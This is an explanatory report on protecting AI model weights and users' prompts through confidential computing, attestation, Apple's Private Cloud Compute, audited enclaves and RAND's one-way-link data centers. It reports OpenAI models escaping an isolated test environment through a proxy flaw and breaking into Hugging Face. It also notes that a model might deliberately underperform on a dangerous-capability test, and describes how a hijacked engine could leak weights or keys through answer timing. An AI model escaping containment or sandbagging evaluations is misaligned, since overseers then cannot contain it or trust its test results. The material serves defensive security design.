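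Attestation normally happens once, at startup, and shows only which code the server loaded. If a customer later sends a prompt that exploits a flaw in the engine, the attacker's code may run inside the enclave, next to the decrypted weights, while the attestation report remains valid. Nvidia says its architecture doesn't cover application vulnerabilities. The enclave removes most of the cloud company's software from the trusted computing base, but the developer's engine remains in it, along with the engine's libraries and operating system. A smaller or formally verified engine would reduce this risk.

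### Who approves a new image

Anyone who can edit the approved list can get the weights. A thief could write a program that copies the weights to outside storage, add the program's measurements to the list, and run it. The attestation report would be accurate, and the key service would release the key as its policy required.

Who can edit the list depends partly on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

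- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient because it may already support attestation. But a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, change the policy, and decrypt them. The cloud company could also bypass the policy.
- A key service on the developer's own machine avoids both problems. The developer then has to protect the master key and write code that checks attestation reports correctly, which is hard.
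- A key service inside the enclave keeps the master key there permanently. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service might have to run without interruption to keep its keys.

Reviewers read source code, but the hardware measures the finished program, so approving an image also requires showing that the program was built from that source. An attacker who controls the build machine could add code that leaks the weights, and reviewers would find nothing wrong with the source. The trusted computing base therefore includes the build process, the compiler and every tool the build machine downloads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that developers were downloading tools for building Intel enclaves over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have replaced them.

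The best remedy is a reproducible build, which always produces an identical image from the same source. The developer, the cloud company and an auditor can each build the image and compare measurements. If a measurement differs, somebody's source or tools have changed. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the enclave. Without a reproducible build, reviewers can use software to compare the finished program with its source, or the parties can adopt a program that a third party has built and checked.

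The developer also has to remove old images from the approved list. Suppose version 12 of the engine has a flaw that lets a malformed prompt take control of the enclave. The developer approves version 13 but forgets to remove version 12. An intruder on the server can then start version 12, wait for it to receive the key, and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack.

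They expect a well-designed image to change rarely, because it contains no weights or secrets and can load many different models. That may be optimistic for a large service, whose engineers keep updating the engine to make it faster. Each update produces new measurements that somebody must approve. To check past approvals, an auditor would need a complete history of the list of approved measurements, such as the public log Apple keeps for its AI servers.

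The key service should also record every release of the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An auditor could learn from the release records which image received the key and when, but not whether someone copied the weights before the developer encrypted them. If the developer trained the model outside an enclave, unencrypted copies exist before that step. The developer can destroy them once the encrypted copy is ready, or train the model inside an enclave too.

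### The customer's prompts and the developer's weights

The same hardware can protect the customer's data, the developer's weights, or both. Suppose a law firm sends a contract to the model. If the cloud company decrypts the request at its own gateway before passing it to the enclave, the company can read the contract but not the weights. If the law firm first checks the enclave's attestation report and encrypts the contract with the enclave's public key, the cloud company can't read the contract either.

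The law firm also needs to know what the enclave does with the contract. An approved program could still log every prompt for the developer to read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting customers audit the source code. With end-to-end encryption, any misuse filter for prompts would also have to run inside the enclave and would become part of the approved image.

Whether it matters more to protect the weights or the users' data depends on who runs the servers. Apple is expanding its Private Cloud Compute service to Nvidia's confidential GPUs in Google's cloud, mainly to protect users' data. Google also offers its Gemini models on customers' own premises, where a customer could copy unprotected weights. IT-Online reports that this version uses confidential computing to protect both the model and the customer's prompts. Neither arrangement prevents distillation.

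### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into two groups. One group, systemic risks, comes from the components the design depends on. These risks include flaws in the processor, the GPU or the hypervisor, malicious changes by a supplier, advances in code-breaking, and theft of the keys that sign attestation reports. A developer can install patches promptly but usually can't repair the components itself. For SL5, RAND recommends employing a team to search for unknown flaws in these components.

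Several such flaws have emerged in recent years. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software-only attack to defeat the integrity protection of SEV-SNP, AMD's enclave technology for virtual machines. In 2024, the HyperTheft attack extracted model weights through a side channel. In February 2025, Google reported that a weakness in how AMD processors checked their own low-level updates allowed malicious updates to load on machines that used SEV-SNP.

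Introduced risks come from mistakes the developer makes in building and running its own system. The developer might leave debug mode on, which lets the host inspect the enclave, or let too many people edit the key service's policy. It might also encrypt too much data with one key, because weights are so large that they could exceed an encryption method's safe limit sooner than most other files. Security reviews and red-teaming can find many of these mistakes, so an auditor should probably look for them first.

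### What confidential computing costs on a GPU

Protection has little effect on the GPU's calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a protected Nvidia B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU can't read the enclave's memory directly, so commands and data have to pass through an encrypted channel, which adds time to each transfer.

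Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this delay on a B200. Starting one GPU program took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection, an increase of about 12. In one test, vLLM started about 185 programs for each step of decoding:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, so the calculation accounts for nearly all the difference. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The extra time per step is roughly fixed, so larger batches spread it over more tokens. Engineers can also record a long series of GPU programs as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, and start them all with one command.

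These changes explain much of the disagreement between published figures:

| Hardware and workload | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched SGLang | under 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, tuned software, long answers | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, tuned software, long answers | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
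| Eight B200s, tuned software, short answers | about 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300, default vLLM, two dense models | 13–14% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300, default vLLM, two mixture-of-experts models | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |

Some default settings make the problem worse. vLLM normally saves time by copying results from the GPU while it prepares the next step. With protection on, these copies have to wait for one another, so the technique slows vLLM down. When Yin and Wang turned it off, a protected B300 went from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected B300 produced 4,153 with the technique off, about 1 percent more, and 4,522 with it on.

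Loading the weights can also take much longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with vLLM's default loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they designed for protected GPUs. The delay matters when a developer has to restart servers quickly after a failure, or after removing a flawed image from the approved list.

Nvidia's own figure, up to 98 percent of normal speed, is consistent with the better results in the table. Both research teams work for confidential-computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, so they have a commercial interest in low overhead. Most of the results come from single runs, and differences of a few percentage points may be noise. Still, a developer that tunes its software can probably protect inference by giving up a few percent of its capacity, so the slowdown is a weak reason to leave weights exposed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the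 security guarantee holds and measured only the overhead.

### How many GPUs can share one protected environment

GPUs that share a large model usually exchange data over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. Support for protecting such groups has changed quickly:

| Hardware | GPUs in one protected group | Data on NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), standard mode | 1 | NVLink not used |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8, all for one customer | Not encrypted |
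| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

In its announcement of Protected PCIe, Nvidia explained that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Sources on Blackwell disagree because the software arrived after the hardware. Nvidia's release notes from August 2025 list only single-GPU protection for the B200. A user later confirmed in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a newer driver. By mid-2026, Nvidia listed encrypted groups of up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the B300, and Asad and Grunseid had run models on eight B200s.

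Nvidia announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, in January 2026. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. Partners were due to offer it from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists Rubin among the supported GPUs. On October 21, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run protected models on other companies' dedicated servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

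In late 2026, a developer can protect a model that fits on eight Blackwell GPUs in one server, and Nvidia offers the same protection for a full Rubin rack. The measurements above cover at most eight GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

Sharing a server among customers adds another gap. On the B300, a program called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two protected customers side by side, and each could see only its own two GPUs. But Fabric Manager runs on the cloud company's side, and attestation doesn't cover it or the routing tables that direct NVLink traffic, so a customer has to trust the cloud company for both.

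### Physical attacks on the processor's memory

The most serious evidence against this design is TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed in October 2025. Using equipment costing under $1,000, they observed the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted cryptographic keys from AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent, TDX. This worked even with Ciphertext Hiding, a newer AMD protection. In some cases they obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

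An attestation key is more useful to a thief than the contents of one enclave, because whoever has it can sign a report that lists an approved image while running something else. The key service would then encrypt the data key so that the thief can decrypt it. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor, the thief may not need access to the developer's servers, since an attestation key from a machine the thief bought could be enough.

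SecurityWeek reports that attackers could use the stolen keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU protection, which also depends on the CPU's attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a possible design in which only the GPU can decrypt the weights and the CPU passes on encrypted data. That would keep unencrypted weights out of the CPU's memory, but Nvidia's current attestation combines evidence from both processors.

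AMD replied that it did not plan to provide a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also published an advisory.

The attack requires physical access to a machine and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the operating system's kernel. These requirements wouldn't stop a dishonest cloud company, which has both. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that people use enclaves because they are sending data to servers they don't control.

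Four months before TEE.fail, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed physical attacks and stolen attestation keys among the systemic risks. They also adopted an industry group's modest standard for success, making it uneconomic to read an enclave's contents. By that standard, the enclave alone is inadequate against someone who can open the server, because the attack equipment costs far less than training a frontier model.

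### Which attackers the design stops

The design should stop a thief who copies the encrypted weights from storage, another customer on the same server, and a cloud administrator or intruder who controls the host's software but can't touch the hardware. This holds only if the processor has no exploitable flaw, the approved images are sound, and the cloud company can't edit the key service's policy. Many attackers fit these descriptions, and ordinary encryption of stored files stops only those who copy the weights from storage.

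Confidential inference doesn't stop a developer's employee who can approve a malicious image, an attacker who controls the build machine, or a customer who finds a flaw in the engine. It also can't stop the cloud company from switching the server off.

Leading states may be able to recruit a technician, intercept a server during delivery, or buy an identical machine and extract its keys. RAND's top two security levels call for enclaves that resist physical attack, which AMD says SEV-SNP is not designed to do. A developer that wants protection against states therefore needs guarded buildings and control over how its hardware is delivered. Its key service should also accept reports only from individual machines the developer has registered, so a key stolen from any other machine is useless.

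## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: letting outsiders check what a server runs

In confidential inference, whoever controls the list of approved images decides which code may handle prompts and weights. Apple publishes its equivalent of that list. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process on its own. Before a device sends a request, it checks that the server runs software recorded in a public log. Anyone can download and examine that software.

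Apple built PCC to protect users' data, not its model weights. But a frontier developer could use the same methods to show customers what its serving endpoint does with their prompts, or to show an auditor which code can access the weights.

### Five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's original design document, starts from the weaknesses of ordinary cloud services. A company may promise not to log prompts, but an update could start logging them by accident and no outsider would know. During an outage, administrators can often open a remote shell, a command line that gives them broad control of a server. Apple set five requirements for PCC:

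- **Stateless computation:** a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical limits protect the data, without relying on outside components such as load balancers.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff can't bypass the protections, even to fix an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker who takes over a few servers can't steer a chosen person's requests to them.
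- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can inspect the software and confirm that production servers run the same software.

The security firm Trail of Bits says in *PCC* (2024) that the first requirement can hold if Apple only runs models on PCC, but not if Apple also trains them there, because training retains data.

### What Apple left out of the server

Each PCC server, or node, has Apple's own chips and a reduced, hardened operating system derived from iOS and macOS, with no remote shell or debugging tools. The node runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that node, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running.

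Apple also left out general-purpose logging. An ordinary server program can write any text to its log, so an engineer investigating an error might record thousands of prompts. A PCC node can send out only logs and metrics whose structure Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. In a hypothetical example, a node reports that a request took 1.8 seconds and produced 240 tokens, but has no field for the text of the prompt or response.

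If a program writes personal data to the disk by mistake, the data becomes unreadable when the node restarts, because the node encrypts that part of the disk with a random key and replaces the key at every restart.

### One request, from phone to server

Suppose Maya asks her phone to summarize some private messages, and the task needs a larger model than the phone can run:

1. **The phone prepares a single-use credential.** This proves that it may use PCC without identifying Maya.
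2. **An outside company relays the request.** The relay hides the phone's network address from Apple.
3. **Apple's load balancer suggests some nodes.** It knows which model the phone wants, but not who is asking.
4. **The phone checks each node.** It needs a valid hardware certificate and an attestation whose measurements match a release in the public log. The phone encrypts nothing for a node that fails.
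5. **The phone encrypts the messages for the nodes that passed.** The relay and the load balancer can't decrypt them.
6. **A node answers and deletes the data.**

The credential relies on a blind signature, with which Apple signs a number it can't see. Let *m* be the number, *r* a random number that the phone keeps secret, *e* and *n* Apple's public values, and *d* Apple's private key. In simplified form:

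- the phone sends m · r^e mod n
- Apple returns (m · r^e)^d = m^d · r mod n
- the phone divides by r to get m^d mod n, a valid signature on m

Apple saw neither *m* nor the final signature, so when the phone presents them later, Apple can tell that the credential is genuine but not which phone received it.

Encrypting each request for only some of the nodes limits the damage from a compromised one. If a fleet had 10,000 nodes and the load balancer suggested 50 at random for each request, a single compromised node could decrypt about 0.5 percent of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose to include Maya's. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could include the compromised node in every set of 50, so Apple made the selection open to statistical checks that could detect such a bias.

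The phone itself enforces the log check. Anyone who could change its software to skip step 4 would defeat the system, so an auditor has to examine the phone's software too.

The hardware certificate depends on how Apple inspects and installs its servers. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Each node must pass five checks before Apple certifies it, and Apple compares the node's software measurements with the public log. EY didn't assess the AI service, or physical security at the three companies that rent data center space to Apple. The report's terms also bar readers outside a few named groups from relying on it, which limits its use as public evidence.

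### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promises to publish every production image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the related software update comes out first. Phones may therefore trust a release before outsiders can examine it. The log entry still commits Apple to one exact image, so if Apple later published a cleaned-up version, it wouldn't match the entry.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log, start a release in a virtual machine, send requests to demonstration models, and modify or debug the software. The virtual machine uses an adapted kernel and startup process, so it doesn't reproduce a production node exactly.

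Apple has also published source code for several components, under a license that limits its use. These include the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the phone that enforces the log check, and the filter that controls which logs leave a node. For other components, researchers have to work from the compiled code, which is slower, and they can't check the whole image with a reproducible build.

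To encourage the work, Apple pays for reports of flaws:

| What the attacker achieves | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Runs arbitrary code with any privileges, remotely | $1,000,000 |
| Obtains request data or sensitive details about requests, remotely | $250,000 |
| Obtains such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
| Runs unattested code from a privileged position on the network | $100,000 |
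| Finds data exposed by a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

Google took a more limited approach with Private AI Compute. An external auditor validated the design of the first release, and Google left deeper independent verification for later. NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected parts, including some source code and the service's transparency log. Such a reviewer may see source code that outside researchers checking Apple's service can't, but customers have to trust a reviewer they didn't choose. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) defines its three levels of transparency by who provides the assurance.

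### A flaw that the log check did not reveal

In July 2026, the security firm Sentry published a description of a serious flaw that its researcher Drinor Selmanaj had found using Apple's tools. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the program that sets up a node at startup unpacked some archives without checking where their files would go. An attacker who supplied the node's configuration could write files as the node's most privileged user, and those files remained when the node began normal work.

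Selmanaj used this to send operational data from a research node to his own server. The data included token counts, timings and request identifiers, but no prompt text, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026). Nobody reported an attack on production servers. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000.

The Space Lab also reports that the altered node and a clean one matched in every attestation field Selmanaj could inspect. The altered node still ran the published code, but a changed settings file made that code send data elsewhere. An auditor therefore needs to know which settings can change a server's behavior and whether the attestation covers them.

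The discovery is good evidence for opening the system to outsiders, because Sentry noticed in Apple's published source that a function meant to validate part of the configuration was empty. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will look soon. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists every release before the fix as affected, so the mistake may have been there since PCC's launch.

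### Google's cloud and a larger system

Apple's expansion of PCC to Google's cloud, announced in June 2026, uses Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company built its new models using the technologies behind Google's Gemini. The models remain Apple's, and only Apple approves the software its devices will trust. According to EY, requests that users send to ChatGPT through Apple's features don't go through PCC.

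The Intel processors use TDX, one of the technologies from which TEE.fail extracted keys. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps a verifiable ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, which should make it harder to slip in a different one. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple also treats the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base and applies its publication rules to them.

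These measures reduce the risk from any one supplier, but an auditor now has to examine hardware and firmware from several companies. The protections were incomplete at the announcement, and MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple would add the rest during beta testing. Apple has promised researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, which would let them test what a virtual machine can't reproduce.

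PCC also does more than it did in 2024. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new table of contents for Apple's PCC security guide. The new contents include image generation, speech synthesis, analysis of home security video, and an agent that keeps limited information between requests. The agent makes the claim that PCC is "stateless" harder to check, because an auditor has to establish what the agent keeps and when it deletes it.

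### Committing to a model's weights

Even if a customer knows which program a server runs, the operator could load a different model into it. An operator might save money by serving a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely and may give worse answers. Attestation at startup doesn't reveal this, because the server reads the weights from disk later.

Tinfoil, a company that runs models in enclaves, has published a solution called Modelwrap (Tinfoil, 2026). Modelwrap builds a hash tree over the weights and puts its root in the settings that the hardware measures at startup. The Linux component dm-verity then checks each block of the file against the root as the server reads it, and the read fails if the operator has changed even one bit. The attestation therefore covers weights that the server hasn't loaded yet.

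A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block, and four rounds of grouping reduce the whole file to one root. The extra storage is roughly

1/128 + 1/128² + … ≈ 0.8%

which matches what Tinfoil measured. Reading the weights from a fast disk took about 80 percent longer, but answers came at full speed once the model was in GPU memory. Preparing the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took under 14 minutes, and an operator needs to do it only once per version.

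Anyone can download a public model's weights, compute the root and compare it with the attestation. If the weights are secret, customers can confirm only that they haven't changed since their last request. That is still useful to a developer that wants to keep its weights private, since it could publish the root without revealing them. But a customer would need other evidence that the model with that root had passed any particular test.

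### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to supply that evidence when neither side wants to share its files. The developer wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that had them could train the model to pass. The design has three steps:

1. **Prepare the model.** If the model is too large for the audit, an enclave makes a quantized version and signs the hashes of both versions. This step is optional.
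2. **Run the audit.** The developer and the auditor each check an enclave's attestation, then send it their encrypted files. The enclave runs the tests and releases one combined result, which goes into a public log.
3. **Serve the model.** Another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the audit. It signs every answer it gives a user.

In simplified form, the two signed records are:

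- audit record = SIGN(HASH(model) ‖ HASH(tests) ‖ result)
- answer record = SIGN(HASH(model) ‖ prompt ‖ answer ‖ result)

The model's hash appears in both, so a user can check that the answer came from the model that received the result.

The researchers built a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves with a quantized version of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. The enclaves had no GPU, which made them slow:

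| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Knowledge test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized model, CPU with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Quantized model, CPU without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Full-precision model, GPU without enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 as the ratio to GPU inference, but that figure is for the CPU without an enclave. They estimated that enclaves with GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times. Later measurements on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, where protection often added only a few percent, suggest it could fall much further.

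The quantized version scored 7.5 points lower than the full one, partly because of its lower precision. This gap is a problem if a developer audits the quantized version and serves the full one, because the signed hashes prove how the two are related, but not that they behave alike.

The method also can't make a poor test informative. A model might deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, and the enclave would still sign the misleading result.

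### Investigating abuse without operator logs

If someone sends 10,000 requests to an ordinary API to plan a cyberattack or distill the model, an investigator can group the requests by account, read them and close the account. On PCC, the same requests would arrive through a relay with 10,000 unrelated credentials, so Apple couldn't tell whether they came from one person or many, and the nodes would delete the text after answering.

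Apple argues that powerful operator tools are a danger. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials because of the access they give, and an honest administrator who backs up a live server may copy personal data by accident. Apple's approved metrics let staff monitor the service without such tools. This works well for outages but less well for abuse, since a count of requests doesn't identify an attacker.

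With Schnabl and colleagues' signed answers, a user who receives a harmful answer could show a regulator which model produced it and how that model did in its audit. However, an attacker who got the answer they wanted would have no reason to report it.

Apple loses little by being unable to trace its users, because an assistant that summarizes messages gives criminals little help. A developer whose model can find flaws in software has much stronger reasons to keep records.

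Such a developer could keep more records than Apple and still let customers verify its promises. It could publish its logging code, as Apple does with its log filter, and include that code in the attested image, so that customers could check exactly what it keeps. The code might keep only requests that a misuse filter flags, delete them after 30 days, and encrypt them so that only a few investigators can read them. However, attackers could study the published code too, and any abuse that the filter missed would leave no records to investigate.

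## RAND's secure inference data center: one-way links and a fixed system

Apple's Private Cloud Compute has to respond to requests from phones over the public internet, and Apple keeps adding features to it. A developer that fears theft by a hostile state may want a much more closed system for its most valuable model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building used only to run trained models. RAND calls it a secure inference data center (SIDC) and intends it to meet Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level of RAND's scale.

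The design splits the system into strictly separate partitions, uses one-way links called data diodes, and relies on formally verified protocols to pass data between partitions. Together, these measures are meant to protect the weights, algorithms and users' data from theft and tampering.

RAND says proven technologies are enough to build an SIDC today. Two years earlier, RAND (2024) said that some of the measures needed against the most capable states weren't yet feasible. Much of the difference is probably because an SIDC doesn't have to support training or research. RAND also recommends that organizations start on detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is about the available technology rather than a tested facility.

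### What a data diode guarantees

Mercury Systems, a defense electronics company, describes a data diode as having two halves, one that can only send and one that can only receive. In a typical fiber-optic diode, the sending half has a light source but no detector, and the receiving half has a detector but no light source, so an attacker who takes complete control of the computer on the receiving side still can't send anything back through the diode.

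Software can also enforce a one-way rule, but less reliably. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) compares three ways to deliver data to an isolated AI terminal: a broadcast receiver with no transmitter, a certified data diode, and an ordinary internet connection with outgoing traffic disabled. The two hardware methods stay one-way even if the terminal's software is faulty, while the third depends on correct software and settings.

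In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped from what the company had described as "a highly isolated environment" and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. OpenAI (2026) explained that the environment had no direct internet access, but that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a program that fetches outside data for machines that can't do so themselves. This kind of isolation fails once somebody finds a flaw in the proxy. With an inbound diode instead, staff would have had to choose the files in advance and send them in, because nothing inside could have sent out a request.

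The lack of a return path also makes ordinary communication harder. TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, resends data until the other side confirms its arrival. WireGuard can't create session keys until the other machine answers its handshake. Neither works across a single diode, so the sender has to repeat its data, or add redundant data, without confirmation of what arrived. If each copy of a packet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, and the losses are independent, sending three copies cuts the chance of losing all of them to 1 in a billion.

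A diode can carry harmful data as readily as harmless data. Srinivasan and Vasu's examples include a packet that overflows the decoder, a tampered model update, and a compressed file that expands until the machine runs out of memory. In their design, the terminal checks a signature before it interprets anything else, so an attacker would need the signing key. They prove that no remote attacker can reach the terminal, but only by classifying a compromised broadcaster as a supply-chain threat instead of a remote one. They have also applied for a patent on parts of the design.

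The guarantee also covers only the diode's own cable. Data could still leave through a forgotten second cable, a technician's storage device or faint radio signals from the equipment.

### How a request enters and an answer leaves

An inference service needs both questions and answers, so it needs at least one link in each direction. As an invented and much simplified example, suppose an analyst at a government agency asks a model to compare two intelligence reports. The building has three partitions, for intake, the model and release:

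1. **The request enters through an inbound diode.** The intake partition checks the analyst's signature and the request's format and length, then gives the request a number.
2. **The intake partition sends two messages through separate diodes.** The model partition receives the request and its number. The release partition receives the number and the analyst's address, but not the request.
3. **The model partition computes an answer.** It holds the weights, and its only outgoing link is a diode to the release partition.
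4. **The release partition checks the answer.** If the number matches a request that is still waiting, it sends the answer to the analyst through an outbound diode.

If no answer arrives within ten minutes, the release partition can report the failure to the analyst. The intake partition receives no notice of the failure because no link leads back to it.

An attacker who can send requests and read the answers still has two-way communication with the model, even though each link runs one way. The diodes help by forcing everything through two checkpoints. If a malicious request exploits a flaw in the inference engine and gives the attacker control of the model partition, the attacker can read the weights but can't connect to the internet, alter the intake checks, or send anything out except through the release partition.

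The attacker could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, so the data center also needs a limit on how much data leaves.

### What a proof about the partitions must establish

RAND calls for formal verification of the protocols between partitions. In the example, the most important proof would concern the release partition. For every answer *a* that it sends, the proof should show that:

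- the intake partition had accepted a request *r* with number(a) = number(r);
- recipient(a) = sender(r);
- no other answer sent has the same number;
- length(a) ≤ L, where L is a fixed limit.

These statements must hold whatever the model partition sends, since an attacker may control it. Enforcing them would stop a hijacked engine from contacting an outsider, sending unrequested messages or answering one request repeatedly. It wouldn't stop the engine from copying one analyst's question into another analyst's answer, because that answer would still have a valid number, recipient and length. Clearing the engine's memory between users would reduce that risk.

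The proof also has to cover the program that reads each message, because a malformed message could otherwise take over the checkpoint. Engineers can write the permitted format as a formal grammar and use a tool to turn the grammar into a circuit that accepts only matching messages. The circuit has no operating system to attack, and its function is narrow enough to verify.

Even a valid answer can carry hidden information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) notes that it could be hidden in the timing of messages and in the headers that network protocols add to them. If a hijacked engine could choose which of 16 time slots each answer leaves in, each choice would carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A million answers would leak only 500 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of a large model's weights. But 64 answers would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy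 of the weights could then decrypt it. The release partition could prevent this by sending answers of a fixed length at fixed times, though this would make the system somewhat slower.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* also proposes a way to audit the traffic afterwards. A passive tap on every wire into or out of the data center computes a hash of the traffic. An auditor can later challenge the operator to produce the data behind a hash, and the operator sends it to a facility that checks it for compliance and keeps the contents private. A gateway removes the timing and header channels, which hashes can't reveal. Auditing this way should be easier in a building with a few one-way links than in an ordinary data center with many connections, but it covers only tapped wires.

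### From concept to circuit

RAND calls its engineering method "concept-to-circuit". It favors a minimal set of purpose-built features and uses formal methods for the components that need the most assurance.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026) describes a similar way to design an AI data center that can withstand a state attacker. Comer, who works on AI security at RAND, and Young used STPA, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an organization wants to avoid and derives the constraints its system must obey. They listed the steps the data center had to perform, aggressively removed unnecessary steps and features, specified how each remaining controller should behave, and repeated the process.

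Their main decisions are close to the constraints in RAND's August report. The right-hand column gives the probable consequences:

| Topic | Decision | Probable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delay | Staff can stop the system for checks, but users may have to wait |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No remote administration to attack, but no quick fixes either |
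| Design approach | Custom and special-purpose | Fewer features to verify, but higher design costs |
| Physical supplies | Restricted | Fewer chances to bring in tampered parts, but slower repairs |
| People | Minimal presence on site | Fewer possible insiders, but fewer people to notice a fault |

Removing one feature often makes others unnecessary. If nobody can log in remotely, the building doesn't need a login server, a password-reset system or software to monitor remote sessions, and the auditor doesn't have to examine any of these.

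Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential. The experience of the seL4 and Amazon teams supports this view, since both had to spend time repairing proofs when their code changed. If the software in an SIDC rarely changes, its operator can rely on a single proof for longer. The list of approved programs also stays short, so an auditor could realistically check every entry. But a flaw discovered after the data center opens could halt the service until a new version passes verification.

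### The SL5 Standard

An inference facility can't protect a model during training. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for a developer's whole operation, including training and research. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

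The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, and has 43 controls in 10 families. An overlay keeps NIST's wording and adds details. For example, NIST's control AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain actions, but lets each organization choose which ones. Under the overlay, developers should concentrate on operations that involve their most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of five clearance levels.

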